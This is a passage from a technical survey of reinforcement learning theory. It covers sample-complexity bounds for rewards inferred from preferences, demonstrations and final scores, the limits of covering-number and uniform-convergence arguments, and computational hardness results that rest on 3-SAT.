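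Levy and Mansour's bound for squared loss has the same structure, but more extreme. Its factor of H¹³ combines one factor of H from using separate episodes for each layer, two from the difficulty of reaching rare states, and ten from the required accuracy of the dynamics. If the number of layers doubles and each still has ten states, S also doubles. The bound then grows by a factor of 2²⁸, or about 270 million, while the term log(H/δ) increases by 0.7.

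If all layers share one reward function and one dynamics function, the failure probability no longer has to be divided across layers. The example with ten layers then has three events instead of 30, and each fit needs about 7,400 fewer samples, or 2%. Sharing data across layers has a much larger effect, because it can reduce the number of episodes by up to a factor of ten, but the proof must then use a martingale bound instead of Hoeffding's inequality.

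## Rewards inferred from preferences, demonstrations or total scores, 2023 to 2026

The agents in the previous sections either know the rewards or observe one at every step, but in many tasks the agent can do neither. People who help to train a language model can say which of two answers they prefer, but can't assign a reward to each word. A driver can demonstrate a route without being able to write down a reward function, and a clinical trial may record only whether each patient recovered. In each case the agent still sees states and actions, so it can fit a dynamics model as before. The reward model is harder to learn, because very different reward functions can fit the same data.

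### From rewards to choice probabilities

In the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, every trajectory τ has a total reward r(τ), and a person who compares two trajectories chooses between them with probability

P( τ₁ preferred to τ₀ ) = σ( r(τ₁) − r(τ₀) ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Two trajectories with equal total rewards are each preferred with probability 0.5, and a trajectory whose total reward is higher by 1 is preferred with probability 0.73. Each candidate reward function therefore assigns a distribution over two outcomes to every pair of trajectories, and the learner can choose the candidate with the highest likelihood on the observed preferences.

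Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) study this estimator on fixed datasets in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The maximum-likelihood theorem requires a bracketing number for the class of choice probabilities, which they observe is of the same order as the covering number because a choice has only two outcomes.

The bracketing number of the choice probabilities at width 2γ is at most the covering number of the reward class at radius γ in sup distance. Given such a cover, replacing a reward function with its nearest centre changes the difference r(τ₁) − r(τ₀) by at most 2γ. The slope of σ is at most ¼, so each of the two choice probabilities changes by at most γ/2. Adding and subtracting γ/2 around the centre's probabilities gives a bracket whose total width over both outcomes is 2γ. For a dynamics model with 250 possible next states, the total would be a sum of 250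 widths instead of two.

Suppose the total reward is linear in 20 features of the trajectory, with feature and parameter vectors of length at most 1. The volume bound and the likelihood theorem then imply that about 98,000 comparisons are enough for a mean squared error of 0.01 in the choice probabilities, with failure probability δ = 0.05.

### What comparisons leave open

Adding 5 to the reward of every trajectory changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons determine the reward function only up to an additive constant. The constant changes the value of every policy equally, so it does not affect which policy is best. But it does affect algorithms that compare values computed from different candidate reward functions, as many cautious or optimistic algorithms do.

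A more expensive difficulty comes from the shape of σ. Raising a trajectory's lead from 0 to 1 raises its chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising the lead from 5 to 6 only raises the chance from 0.993 to 0.998. When one trajectory nearly always wins, the comparisons say little about how much better it is. If total rewards lie between 0 and r_max, Zhan and colleagues measure this loss of information by

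κ = 1 / (smallest slope of σ between −r_max and r_max) = 2 + e^(r_max) + e^(−r_max),

and their sample size is proportional to κ². Raising r_max from 1 to 5 raises κ from 5.1 to 150, which multiplies the number of comparisons by about 875. Even if the permitted loss is also five times as large, the agent needs 35 times as many.

The square in κ² overstates the difficulty. It comes from measuring errors in the choice probabilities by total variation distance, which treats a change from 0.993 to 0.998 the same as one from 0.500 to 0.505. The likelihood theorem also bounds the Hellinger distance, which is more sensitive near 0 and 1. A short calculation shows that the squared error in the reward difference is at most 5κ times the squared Hellinger distance. The factor can therefore be reduced from κ² to 5κ, or from about 22,600 to about 750 at r_max = 5, though it still grows exponentially with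 r_max.

### Fixed datasets of comparisons

The algorithm of Zhan and colleagues receives n pairs of trajectories and one preference for each pair. It keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is close to the maximum, and does the same for the dynamics functions of each layer. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over all combinations of the reward and dynamics functions it has kept.

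The missing constant causes a problem in this last step. If one of the remaining reward functions is 3 lower everywhere than the others, it is always the least favourable, and the others have no effect on the plan. Zhan and colleagues therefore subtract the average reward of a reference distribution of trajectories, computed with the same reward function, so that the constant cancels. They recommend using the trajectories on one side of the compared pairs as the reference. The learned policy is then at least as good as the behaviour that produced those trajectories, when the guarantee holds and the dynamics are known.

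When the dynamics are unknown, the loss compared with a target policy is at most of order

C_r·κ·√( log(N_R/δ)/n ) + H·r_max·C_P·√( log(H·N_P/δ)/n ).

N_R is the bracketing number of the choice probabilities, and N_P is the largest bracketing number of any layer's dynamics class, both at width 1/n. The reward and dynamics classes contribute separate terms. The dynamics term contains log H because the proof divides δ among the fits for different layers. The reward needs no such division because a single fit covers the whole trajectory's reward. The factor H·r_max comes from the simulation lemma.

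C_r and C_P measure coverage. C_P compares dynamics errors under the target policy with those on the data, one step at a time. C_r is the largest error a reward function can make in the average difference between target and reference trajectories, relative to its root-mean-square error on the compared pairs. With known dynamics, 20 features, r_max = 1, C_r² = 10 and a permitted loss of 0.1, the bound requires about 9 million pairs, ignoring constant factors.

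In the worst case, C_r² equals the largest ratio between the probability of a whole trajectory under the target policy and its probability in the data. For example, if the data policy picks the target policy's action half the time at each of 20 steps, the ratio is 2 for each step and 2²⁰, or about one million, for the whole trajectory.

Zhan and colleagues prove that coverage of single steps is not enough, even if the reward is a sum of step rewards. For example, suppose a robot presses a red or a blue button at each of two steps, and the data contain only the sequences red–blue and blue–red, equally often. Each button then appears at each step in half of the data. If the first-step reward for red rises by 0.3 and the second-step reward for blue falls by 0.3, the totals of both recorded sequences stay the same, but the total for red–red rises by 0.3. No number of comparisons between the recorded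 sequences can detect this change, although observing the step rewards would reveal it.

People can also compare single actions instead of whole trajectories. Zhan and colleagues show that coverage of states and pairs of actions is then enough, and that κ depends on the range of the advantages, which can be much smaller than r_max. The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the best action in the same state. But the result assumes that people judge an action by how well an optimal policy would do afterwards, which is hard for someone who does not know the optimal policy.

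### Learning greedily under a KL penalty

An agent that chooses its own comparisons would normally need optimism or some other reason to explore. In the training of language models, however, the usual objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀, typically an earlier version of the model. For a prompt x and a response a with reward R(x, a) between 0 and 1, the objective is

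J(π) = E[ R(x, a) ] − (1/η)·KL(π, π₀),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and a larger η means a weaker penalty. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(a | x)·exp(ηR(x, a)).

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, use a consequence of this formula. The weight exp(ηR) lies between 1 and e^η, so for every candidate reward function, each response is between e^(−η) and e^η times as likely under the best policy as under the reference policy π₀. Data from π₀ therefore cover every policy that could turn out to be best, and the agent needs no exploration bonus. In each round, their algorithm draws one response from its current policy and another from π₀, asks for a preference, refits the reward model by maximum likelihood and adopts the policy that is best for that model.

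The penalty also makes small reward errors cheap. If the agent uses the best policy for an estimate f instead of R, expanding the objective shows that its loss is exactly

(η/2)·Var( f(x, a) − R(x, a) ),

averaged over prompts, with the variance taken under a policy between the chosen one and the best one. The variance ignores any constant added to f, so the part of the reward that comparisons cannot identify drops out. And because the loss is quadratic, reducing the reward error from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the loss a hundredfold.

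The resulting regret over T rounds is at most of order

e^η · d · log(|R|T/δ),

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and d is a version of the eluder dimension. Earlier bounds without the penalty grow as √T. For linear rewards d itself grows with log T, so the bound is then of order log² T. For a fixed dataset, Wu and colleagues give explicit constants: the loss is at most ε after

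m ≥ 6η·exp(2η + 1)·C·log(|R|/δ)/ε

comparisons, where C measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from π₀. With one million candidates, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and C = 1, this is about 203,000 for η = 1 and 3 billion for η = 5. The fast rate is thus useful only under a fairly strong penalty. At η = 1 the best policy can make no response more than 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so there is also less to learn.

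Wu and colleagues prove rates of the same order for preferences that no reward function can describe, such as a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. Their simulations are small, with six actions, linear models and η = 1. Greedy learning had slightly higher regret than optimistic methods, but the regret of both grew at about the same rate.

### Several imperfect judges

Preferences often come from several people or models that disagree systematically. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026), M sources judge every comparison between the agent's trajectory and one from a fixed reference policy. The labels are independent given the two trajectories. Each source's choice probabilities may deviate from an ideal judge's, but its deviations over K episodes add up to at most ω. Regret here is the shortfall in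 the probability that the ideal judge prefers the agent's trajectory to the reference, which avoids the unidentified constant.

The paper's regret bound for K episodes and M feedback sources is of order √(K/M) + ω, apart from logarithms. The first term shrinks as M grows because averaging M independent labels divides their standard deviation by √M. The term ω does not shrink, because all sources may be wrong in the same direction. No algorithm can improve either dependence, since there is a lower bound of order max(√(K/M), ω). With 10,000 episodes, 25 sources and ω = 50, the two terms are 20 and 50 before constants, so adding sources could reduce the total of 70 by at most 20.

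Ignoring the imperfections can lead to much higher regret. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which an optimistic algorithm that treats all labels as unbiased has regret of order ω√K, or 5,000 in this example. The algorithm's confidence set allows for random noise but not for bias, so the set can exclude the true preferences, and the agent then keeps acting on the error. Their own algorithm gives less weight to comparisons where its model's uncertainty is high, because a biased label has the most influence where there are few others.

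When the dynamics are unknown, the full bound has additional terms for learning them. Adding judges cannot reduce these terms, because having more people rate an episode adds no new transitions.

### Demonstrations and an adversarial reward

In imitation learning, the agent receives N trajectories from an expert and may interact with the environment, but never sees a reward. It tries to match the expert under every reward function in a class R, so that

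max over r in R of [ expert's value under r − agent's value under r ] ≤ ε.

The algorithm in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, MB-AIL, learns rewards and dynamics separately. It repeats the following steps for K rounds:

1. Run the latest policy for one episode and store the trajectory.
2. Update the reward function so that the expert's trajectories score higher than those of the agent's past policies. A standard method for online optimisation makes this update, which keeps the reward from changing too abruptly.
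3. Choose the next policy by optimistic maximum likelihood under the current reward, keeping the dynamics models whose log-likelihood is within 7 log(K·N_P/δ) of the maximum. N_P is the bracketing number of the dynamics class.

At the end it picks one of the K policies at random. If the total reward of an episode is at most 1, the required numbers of demonstrations and episodes are, apart from constants and logarithms,

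N = σ_E²·log(N_R/δ)/ε² + log(N_R/δ)/ε,

K = ( 1 + dσ²·log(N_P/δ) + σ²·log(N_R/δ) )/ε² + ( d·log(N_P/δ) + log(N_R/δ) )/ε.

N_R is now the covering number of the reward class, d is a version of the eluder dimension, σ_E² is the largest variance of the expert's total reward under any r in R, and σ² is the largest such variance for any policy the algorithm might choose.

The dynamics class does not appear in N because the algorithm uses demonstrations only to estimate the expert's average total reward under each r, which is uniform convergence for a list of averages. The reward class appears in K, but without the factor d. For 1,000 reward functions, one million dynamics models, d = 20, both variances equal to ¼, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formulas give about 350 demonstrations and 12,000 episodes, with the dynamics accounting for 96% of the episodes.

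Behavioural cloning, the main alternative, fits the expert's actions directly and needs no interaction with the environment. The number of demonstrations it needs depends on the logarithm of the size of the policy class instead of the reward class. MB-AIL therefore needs fewer demonstrations when the reward class is much simpler than the policy class, and none when the reward function is known. But if the expert is deterministic and the environment is random, the number of demonstrations scales as 1/ε for cloning and 1/ε² for MB-AIL. This is because the expert always takes the same action in a given state, while MB-AIL has to average over the randomness in the expert's results.

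The lower bounds are less complete than the upper bounds. For a specially constructed family of problems, any algorithm needs N of order σ²/ε² and K of order

σ²·(log|P|)²·exp(−N)/ε².

The lower bound on N lacks the log|R| factor that appears in the upper bound. The lower bound on K matches the upper bound, apart from logarithms, when demonstrations are scarce. But after 25 demonstrations exp(−N) is about 10⁻¹¹, so the bound on K is uninformative for any ordinary ε. Since the bound on N requires many demonstrations whenever σ is much larger than ε, the two bounds can rarely both be informative.

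The experiments used three simulated robots, with 64 expert trajectories for each, and three random seeds. GAIL and OPT-AIL are imitation methods that learn an adversarial reward without a dynamics model.

| Task | Expert's return | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL | Steps, OPT-AIL | Steps, MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 | 210,000 | 60,000 |
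| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 | 320,000 | 120,000 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 | 220,000 | 90,000 |

MB-AIL reached its best performance with a quarter to two fifths of the interaction that OPT-AIL used. On Humanoid, MB-AIL's return was nearly three times as high, so the step counts there cannot refer to the same level of performance. In another test, on Walker2d, halving the width of the reward network lowered the return only from 4,170 to 4,110, but cutting the policy network from 1,024 to 256 units per layer lowered it to 705. These results fit the idea that rewards are simpler than policies. However, a small network can also fail because it is hard to train, and the number of units is only a rough guide to a covering number.

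### Faster rates for a different objective

*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces both rates from 1/ε² to 1/ε, even for experts who act at random. Its algorithm learns value functions instead of a dynamics model, and adds to the objective a KL penalty on the policy, with weight τ, and a penalty on the squared size of the reward, with weight α. As in the work on greedy sampling, the KL penalty makes the policy's loss quadratic in the errors of its estimated values. The reward penalty adds curvature to the adversary's objective, and the proof uses this curvature to cancel the variance of the sampling errors, much as realizability did for squared loss.

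With fixed weights, the error after K episodes and N demonstrations is of order 1/K + 1/N. This does not contradict the lower bounds above, because the error is now measured on the penalised objective. For the original objective, the bound gives the slow rate again. When α is small, reaching error ε takes on the order of H·log N_R/(αε) demonstrations. Rewards here lie between −1 and 1 at each step, so the reward penalty can be as large as αH/2. Keeping it below ε requires α of order ε/H, which raises the number of demonstrations to order H²·log N_R/ε².

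The number of episodes also depends more strongly on the horizon H than in MB-AIL's bound. For fixed weights, the planning part grows as H⁵, whereas MB-AIL's bound depends on H only through logarithms when the total reward is at most 1. The faster rate is therefore most useful to someone who wants the penalties themselves, for example to keep the policy close to a trusted one.

### One score per episode

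An agent that sees only a final score faces a regression problem in which the score's mean is the sum of H unknown step rewards. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) examines when final scores are enough for efficient exploration. Its positive result depends on coverability. An environment has coverability C if, for each layer, some distribution over state-action pairs gives every pair at least 1/C times the probability it has under any policy the agent might use. The agent need not know this distribution. For the robot on its floor of 250 squares, C is at most 1,000, because the uniform distribution gives every pair a probability of 1/1,000.

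If the classes contain the true reward and value functions, and a further class contains the result of one step of planning from any candidate, the number of episodes is at most of order

C·d·H³/ε²,

ignoring logarithms, where d is the log covering number of the classes and the total reward is at most 1. This is only about H times the bound for agents that see every step reward. For the robot with d = 20, H = 20 and ε = 0.1, it is 16 billion episodes before constants. In each round the algorithm runs one episode for every h, following its new policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy after that. Comparing the scores for neighbouring values of h shows how much the new policy's choice at one step contributes.

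Fitting a reward model to the scores first and then exploring with it can fail. Chen and colleagues give a two-step example in which only the action at the second step matters. The true rewards are 0.20 at the first step, then 0.20 for action A or 0.19 for action B. A rival model predicts 0 at the first step, then 0.38 for A or 0.39 for B. Both models predict a total of 0.39 for B, so they fit equally well as long as the agent only tries B. An agent that adopts the rival model always chooses B and loses 0.01 in every episode. Choosing the reward model and the value function together avoids this problem, because an optimistic agent then selects the true model, which predicts a total of 0.40 for A.

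When transitions are deterministic, the agent does not need a separate reward class. Each step's reward equals the value of the action taken minus the value of the next state, so a candidate value function is enough to predict the total score. This simplifies the algorithm and removes the need for the assumption about planning steps.

The result extends to Bradley–Terry preferences with choice probabilities σ(β·(r(τ₁) − r(τ₀))). This introduces a constant of 4e^(2β)/β² into the proof. The constant is smallest at β = 1, at about 30. It rises to 490 at β = 0.1, where people choose almost at random, and to 19 million at β = 10, where their choices are almost always predictable.

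### Two step rewards that cancel

Without coverability, hiding the step rewards can make an easy problem practically impossible. Chen and colleagues prove this with episodes of two steps and known dynamics. Take a set of unit vectors in d dimensions, any two of which have an inner product of at most ⅔. The set can contain 1.5^(d/2) vectors, which for d = 200 is about 4 · 10¹⁷. One of them, v, is the secret. At the first step the agent chooses a vector a from the set, and a becomes the next state. The average rewards are

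first step: ⅓·( max(⟨a, v⟩ − ⅔, 0) + ⟨a, v⟩ + 1 ),

second step: ⅓·( 1 − ⟨a, v⟩ ).

If the agent sees both rewards, the second shows how close its choice was to the secret. The second reward is linear in v, so every episode gives information about v whatever the agent chose, and on the order of d²/ε² episodes are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 200 and ε = 0.1, d²/ε² is 4 million.

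In the total, the two terms ⟨a, v⟩ cancel:

total = ⅔ + ⅓·max(⟨a, v⟩ − ⅔, 0).

The total is 7/9 if a = v and 6/9 for every other choice. The agent faces the same problem as in the search for the charging station, but with 4 · 10¹⁷ squares instead of 250. Any algorithm that finds a policy within 0.1 of the best with probability at least ¾ needs a number of episodes exponential in d.

The class of candidate reward functions is nevertheless small by the usual measure, the logarithm of its size, which is 40.5 because there is one candidate for each possible secret. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound show that about 2,200 episodes with randomly chosen vectors are enough for the average loss of every candidate to be within 0.1 of its expected loss. But those episodes almost certainly do not include the secret vector, and every candidate whose secret the agent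 has not tried predicts 6/9 in all of them. These candidates therefore have identical average losses, so the agent cannot use the losses to tell which candidate is correct, even though uniform convergence ensures that they are accurate.

The eluder dimension does differ between the two, since it is at most of order d, up to logarithms, for each step reward but one less than the number of vectors for the total. A sum of two functions that are easy to explore can therefore be exponentially hard to explore. The polynomial bound for final scores still holds here, but it gives no useful guarantee because each first action leads to a different state, which makes the coverability C at least 4 · 10¹⁷.

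## Where covering-number bounds fail or say too little, 2019 to 2026

In the secret-vector example, the agent needed exponentially many episodes although its class was small. The opposite can also happen, with a covering-number bound of billions of samples when thousands are enough.

### A network with one million weights

Let the reward model be a neural network with one million weights, each between −1 and 1. Suppose that moving every weight by at most η changes any prediction by at most 1,000η, which is optimistic for a deep network. Dividing each weight's range into 160,000 equal parts and using the midpoints gives a cover at radius γ = 0.00625, so

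log N ≤ 1,000,000 · log(160,000) ≈ 12 million.

With the same loss, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 as for the model with 20 features, uniform convergence requires 3,200 · 12 million ≈ 38 billion samples. If the class contains the truth, the Bernstein argument lowers this to 13 billion for an excess loss of 0.1. The assumption about sensitivity hardly matters, because log N would rise only to 19 million if predictions were a thousand times more sensitive to the weights.

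Practitioners use far fewer samples. The imitation learner MB-AIL did well on simulated robots after 60,000 to 120,000 steps. Its policy networks had 1,024 units per layer, with about a million connections between two such layers. The comparison is loose because a robot's return is not a squared loss. A proper test would train reward or dynamics models on growing datasets and compare the number of samples they need to reach the guaranteed accuracy with the number the theorem prescribes. No such experiment seems to have been published.

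Bounds based on Rademacher complexity can depend on a limit on the size of the weights instead of their number. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued that such bounds may still not explain why deep networks generalize. They found that several bounds based on weight size grew with the number of training examples, while the actual error fell. They also built cases in which every uniform-convergence bound is nearly vacuous, meaning that it allows almost any error rate.

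One of their cases is linear. A numerical version has 1,000 training examples, each with a label y of 1 or −1. Each input consists of one signal, 2y/√1,000, and a million independent Gaussian noise terms whose squares add up to about 32. The learner multiplies each input by its label and adds up the results to get its weights. It predicts an input's label from the sign of the inner product of the weights and the input.

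On a new input, the signal contributes 4y to this inner product and the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1, so the predictor errs about once in 26,000 inputs. On a training input, the score is about 36y, because the weights contain that input's own noise. Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training data, while keeping the signals and labels the same, gives a dataset exactly as probable as the original. The predictor's score on each input in this reversed dataset is about 4y − 32y = −28y, so it gets every label wrong.

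A uniform convergence bound must hold for every predictor in the class on nearly all datasets. Even if the class contains only the predictors that this learner produces from typical data, some typical dataset has a reversal that is also typical. On that reversal, one of these predictors has an average error of 1 but an expected error near 0, so the bound on the gap between the two errors cannot be much below 1. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network trained to separate two concentric spheres.

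But the gap in this example is harmless to ERM, because the expected loss is far below the average loss. Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro argued in 2020 that a weaker form of uniform convergence, which covers only predictors that fit the data perfectly, can explain success in a noisy linear regression problem where the two-sided form cannot. Frederic Koehler and colleagues proved bounds of this type in 2021. Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy instead proposed bounding the error of a simpler surrogate and then the difference between the surrogate and the learned predictor. In the example above, a surrogate could keep the signal weight and drop the other million weights.

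Another reply divides the failure probability unequally. Give each predictor that has a description of b bits the share 2⁻ᵇδ. These shares add up to at most δ if no description is the beginning of another. With probability at least 1 − δ, every such predictor then satisfies

L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + √( (b log 2 + log(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

If a trained network compresses to 10,000 bits, 60,000 examples limit the gap to 0.24, however many weights it had before compression. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used compression to obtain non-vacuous bounds for large language models in 2024. Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in 2025 that bounds of this kind largely explain why large networks generalise. These bounds are less useful for planning data collection, because nobody knows how far a network will compress until after training. As of 2026, no general formula gives a realistic sample size from a network's architecture.

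### A class without the truth

Without realizability, part of the error remains however much data the agent collects. Suppose the best available model is wrong by at most ζ_r in every reward and by at most ζ_P in total variation distance in every row. Applying the simulation lemma to the optimal policy and to the policy that is best in the model limits the loss to

2H·ζ_r + H(H − 1)·ζ_P.

With both errors equal to 0.01, the bound is 4.2 out of a possible 20 for an episode of 20 steps. For 100 steps it is 101 out of a possible 100, which makes it uninformative. ERM can also do worse than this limit where coverage is poor. If a policy visits some state-action pairs C times as often as they appear in the data, a root-mean-square error of ζ on the data can become √C·ζ under that policy.

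Maximum likelihood can choose a much worse model than the best in the class. In the earlier example of wheels that slip on one move in a thousand, suppose the class has only two models, which give slips probabilities of 0 and 0.3. Their total variation distances from the truth are 0.001 and 0.299, but a single slip rules out the first model, which gives slips probability 0, so maximum likelihood picks the second. With 5,000 samples, this happens 99% of the time. Raising the first model's slip probability from 0 to 0.0001 fixes this, because its expected log loss is then only 0.0014 above that of the true distribution, compared with 0.35 for the second model.

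A more radical response is to give up models altogether. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) assumes only a class Π of policies and asks for one whose value is within ε of the best in Π, whatever the environment. Some policy classes then require on the order of

min( A^H, |Π|, SA ) / ε²

samples, even with a simulator, where S counts the states of all layers together. Three simple methods nearly match the three terms. An agent can try every policy in turn, learn the whole table, or choose actions at random and judge each policy by the episodes that happen to agree with it. The last method evaluates all policies on the same data, but with four actions and 20 steps only about one episode in 10¹² agrees with a given policy.

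Many classes are easier than this minimum suggests. The paper measures them by their spanning capacity, the largest number of state-action pairs that the policies in Π can reach at any one layer of any deterministic environment. For example, a class might contain the policy that always sends the robot north, and every policy that does the same except in one square at one step, where it sends the robot south. With 250 squares and 20 steps, this class has 5,001 policies. But in a deterministic environment, an exception makes a difference only if it lies on the always-north policy's path. That path has one square per step, so at most 20 exceptions make a difference, and the spanning capacity is at most 21.

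An agent with a simulator can exploit this by sampling one reward and one next state for each state-action pair that some policy in Π would reach, and reusing the results for all policies. The samples form a random deterministic environment with at most 20 · 21 = 420 pairs, and a policy's total reward in it has the same distribution as in a real episode. If the total reward is at most 1, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound over policies show that about 2,440 such environments, or a million samples, are enough to find a policy within 0.1 of the best. Evaluating each policy separately to the same accuracy would take 12 million episodes.

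Bounded spanning capacity is necessary and sufficient for learning with a simulator, up to factors of H and log |Π|, but it is not sufficient for online learning. An online agent must play whole episodes, so it cannot reset to an earlier state to try another action. If the transitions are random and there are many states, it may never see that state again. The paper constructs a class with bounded spanning capacity for which online learning needs more than polynomially many episodes.

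An additional condition, the sunflower property, restores efficient online learning. It requires a few core policies such that each policy in Π differs from all of them only on paths through a small set of states. The robot's policies satisfy it, with always-north as the core and a single exceptional state for each policy. The log |Π| term, which serves as the log covering number, is the same in both settings, so it does not distinguish them.

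### Few candidates, exponentially many episodes

*Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Chaudhry and Ren's notes on a lecture by Sham Kakade, attributes the success of supervised learning to the reuse of data, because one dataset can be used to test every candidate at once. In a binary tree of depth H with a reward at a single leaf, an episode tests only one of the 2^H leaves. With a linear value function, every observation bears on the same d parameters, but Gellért Weisz, Philip Amortila and Csaba Szepesvári proved in 2020 that this does not rule out such needle-in-a-haystack problems. A 2021 construction by Yuanhao Wang, Ruosong Wang and Kakade shows why linearity is not enough, even when the best action is better than all others by a fixed margin.

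Take m unit vectors in d dimensions, any two of which have an inner product between −¼ and ¼. m can be as large as exp(d/64). Each vector stands for both a state and an action, and the agent doesn't know which of them is the special vector v. In state a, the agent picks an action b ≠ a. Let p = ⟨a, b⟩ + ½, which lies between ¼ and ¾.

- If b is the secret, the agent receives p and the episode ends.
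- If b is any other vector, the agent pays p/2. It moves to state b with probability p, and otherwise the episode ends.

The best continuation from state b is to pick the secret, which is worth ⟨b, v⟩ + ½. The value of picking b in state a is therefore

−p/2 + p·( ⟨b, v⟩ + ½ ) = p·⟨b, v⟩,

which is linear in the known features p·b, with v as the parameter vector. Picking the secret is worth at least ¼ and anything else at most 3/16. At the last layer the reward is p·⟨b, v⟩ itself, so that the values stay linear there too.

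The agent's observations don't depend on v until it picks the secret or survives to the last layer. With d = 2,000 and H = 100, there are about 37 trillion actions and the chance of surviving is below one in two trillion, so any algorithm needs on the order of a trillion episodes. Yet the logarithm of the number of possible secrets is only 31. Even for the class of all linear functions with 2,000 features, the covering argument for the earlier reward model gives a bound of just 37 million samples.

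A simulator would make this problem easy, because the learner could start at the last layer, where 2,000 well-chosen queries determine v. The difficulty is that the transitions keep the agent from reaching the informative rewards, and a covering number for value functions does not measure transitions. Positive results for online learning therefore add a structural assumption, such as linear dynamics, low witness rank, a small eluder dimension or coverability. With linear dynamics, for example, the values of every policy are linear, whereas here only the optimal values are.

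### Enough samples, too little time

Other assumptions keep the number of samples polynomial but leave the computation intractable. For example, polynomially many samples are enough when the optimal values of states and of state-action pairs are both linear in d known features, transitions are deterministic, rewards are noisy and there are only two actions. But Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no randomised algorithm finds a good policy in this setting in polynomial time unless NP = RP, which would mean that randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Few researchers believe this. Without the noise in the rewards, an algorithm can solve the same problem in time proportional to dH.

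The proof turns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to v variables satisfies a list of clauses with three variables each, into an environment. Each state is an assignment. The agent sees a clause that the assignment violates and chooses which of the clause's variables to flip. At least one choice always brings the assignment closer to any given solution. The agent earns a substantial reward for reaching a solution, and otherwise has only a tiny probability of getting a reward at the end of the episode.

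To solve the puzzle, we run the learning algorithm and replace every final reward with 0. If the algorithm receives at most T final rewards, each nonzero in the real environment with probability at most 1/(5T), then by the union bound the real rewards are all 0 with probability at least 4/5. An algorithm that succeeds with probability 9/10 in the real environment therefore succeeds with probability at least (9/10 − 1/5)/(4/5) = 7/8 when every final reward is replaced with 0. When it succeeds, its policy leads to a solution if there is one.

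Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, strengthened the bound by showing that the running time must grow exponentially in the fourth root of the smaller of d and H, up to logarithmic factors. Their construction uses three actions and makes the final rewards exponentially rare. The proof assumes the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for some constant c > 0 no randomised algorithm decides 3-SAT with v variables in time 2^(cv).

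That hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^O(n log log n/√log n), up to a polynomial factor, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another, which is deterministic. Since a deterministic algorithm is a special case of a randomised one, the randomised hypothesis is false too. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since found an elementary proof in 18 pages, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

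The 2023 theorem therefore rests on a refuted premise, as does a weaker, quasi-polynomial bound in the 2022 paper. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) introduces the same hypothesis, so any of its bounds that depend on it also need a new basis. The main 2022 result still stands, because it assumes only that NP and RP differ. The refutation does not settle whether they do, and Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) notes that P versus NP was still open in November.

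The 2023 reduction also remains valid, because a fast enough learning algorithm would still give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. Since the reduction already loses logarithmic factors, it would work with the weaker assumption that 3-SAT with n variables takes time 2^(n/(log n)^k) for some constant k, even with randomisation. Under that assumption, the reduction still gives a bound that is exponential in the fourth root, with more logarithmic factors. The assumption is unproven, but the new algorithms are not fast enough to contradict it. They also don't give a faster way to learn, since the reduction turns 3-SAT instances into environments and not the reverse.

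Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, so nothing has changed for problems of realistic size.

Covering numbers can affect running time much more than sample size. To show that their lower bound is close to tight, Kane and colleagues analyse an algorithm that covers the parameter vectors and tries the policy for each member of the cover. Its running time grows with N instead of log N. For the model with 20 features, a log N of 115 is manageable in a sample bound, but it means the algorithm must try about 10⁵⁰ members.

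Optimistic algorithms maximise over models and policies together, which Song and Sun (2021), in *PC-MLP*, call computationally inefficient. Their algorithm instead fits one dynamics model by maximum likelihood to data from all its earlier policies. It then adds a reward bonus for feature directions that are rare in those data, and uses an existing planner to find the best policy in that model. For linear dynamics, and for nonlinear systems that are linear in known features with Gaussian noise, it needs polynomially many samples and calls to the planner. This result assumes that each call returns the best policy, so it does not address how hard that policy is to compute.

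### Stability instead of a cover

Uniform convergence requires a bound that holds for every function ERM might choose, whereas algorithmic stability measures only how much the chosen function depends on any single sample. An algorithm is β-stable if replacing one of its n samples changes the loss on any input by at most β.

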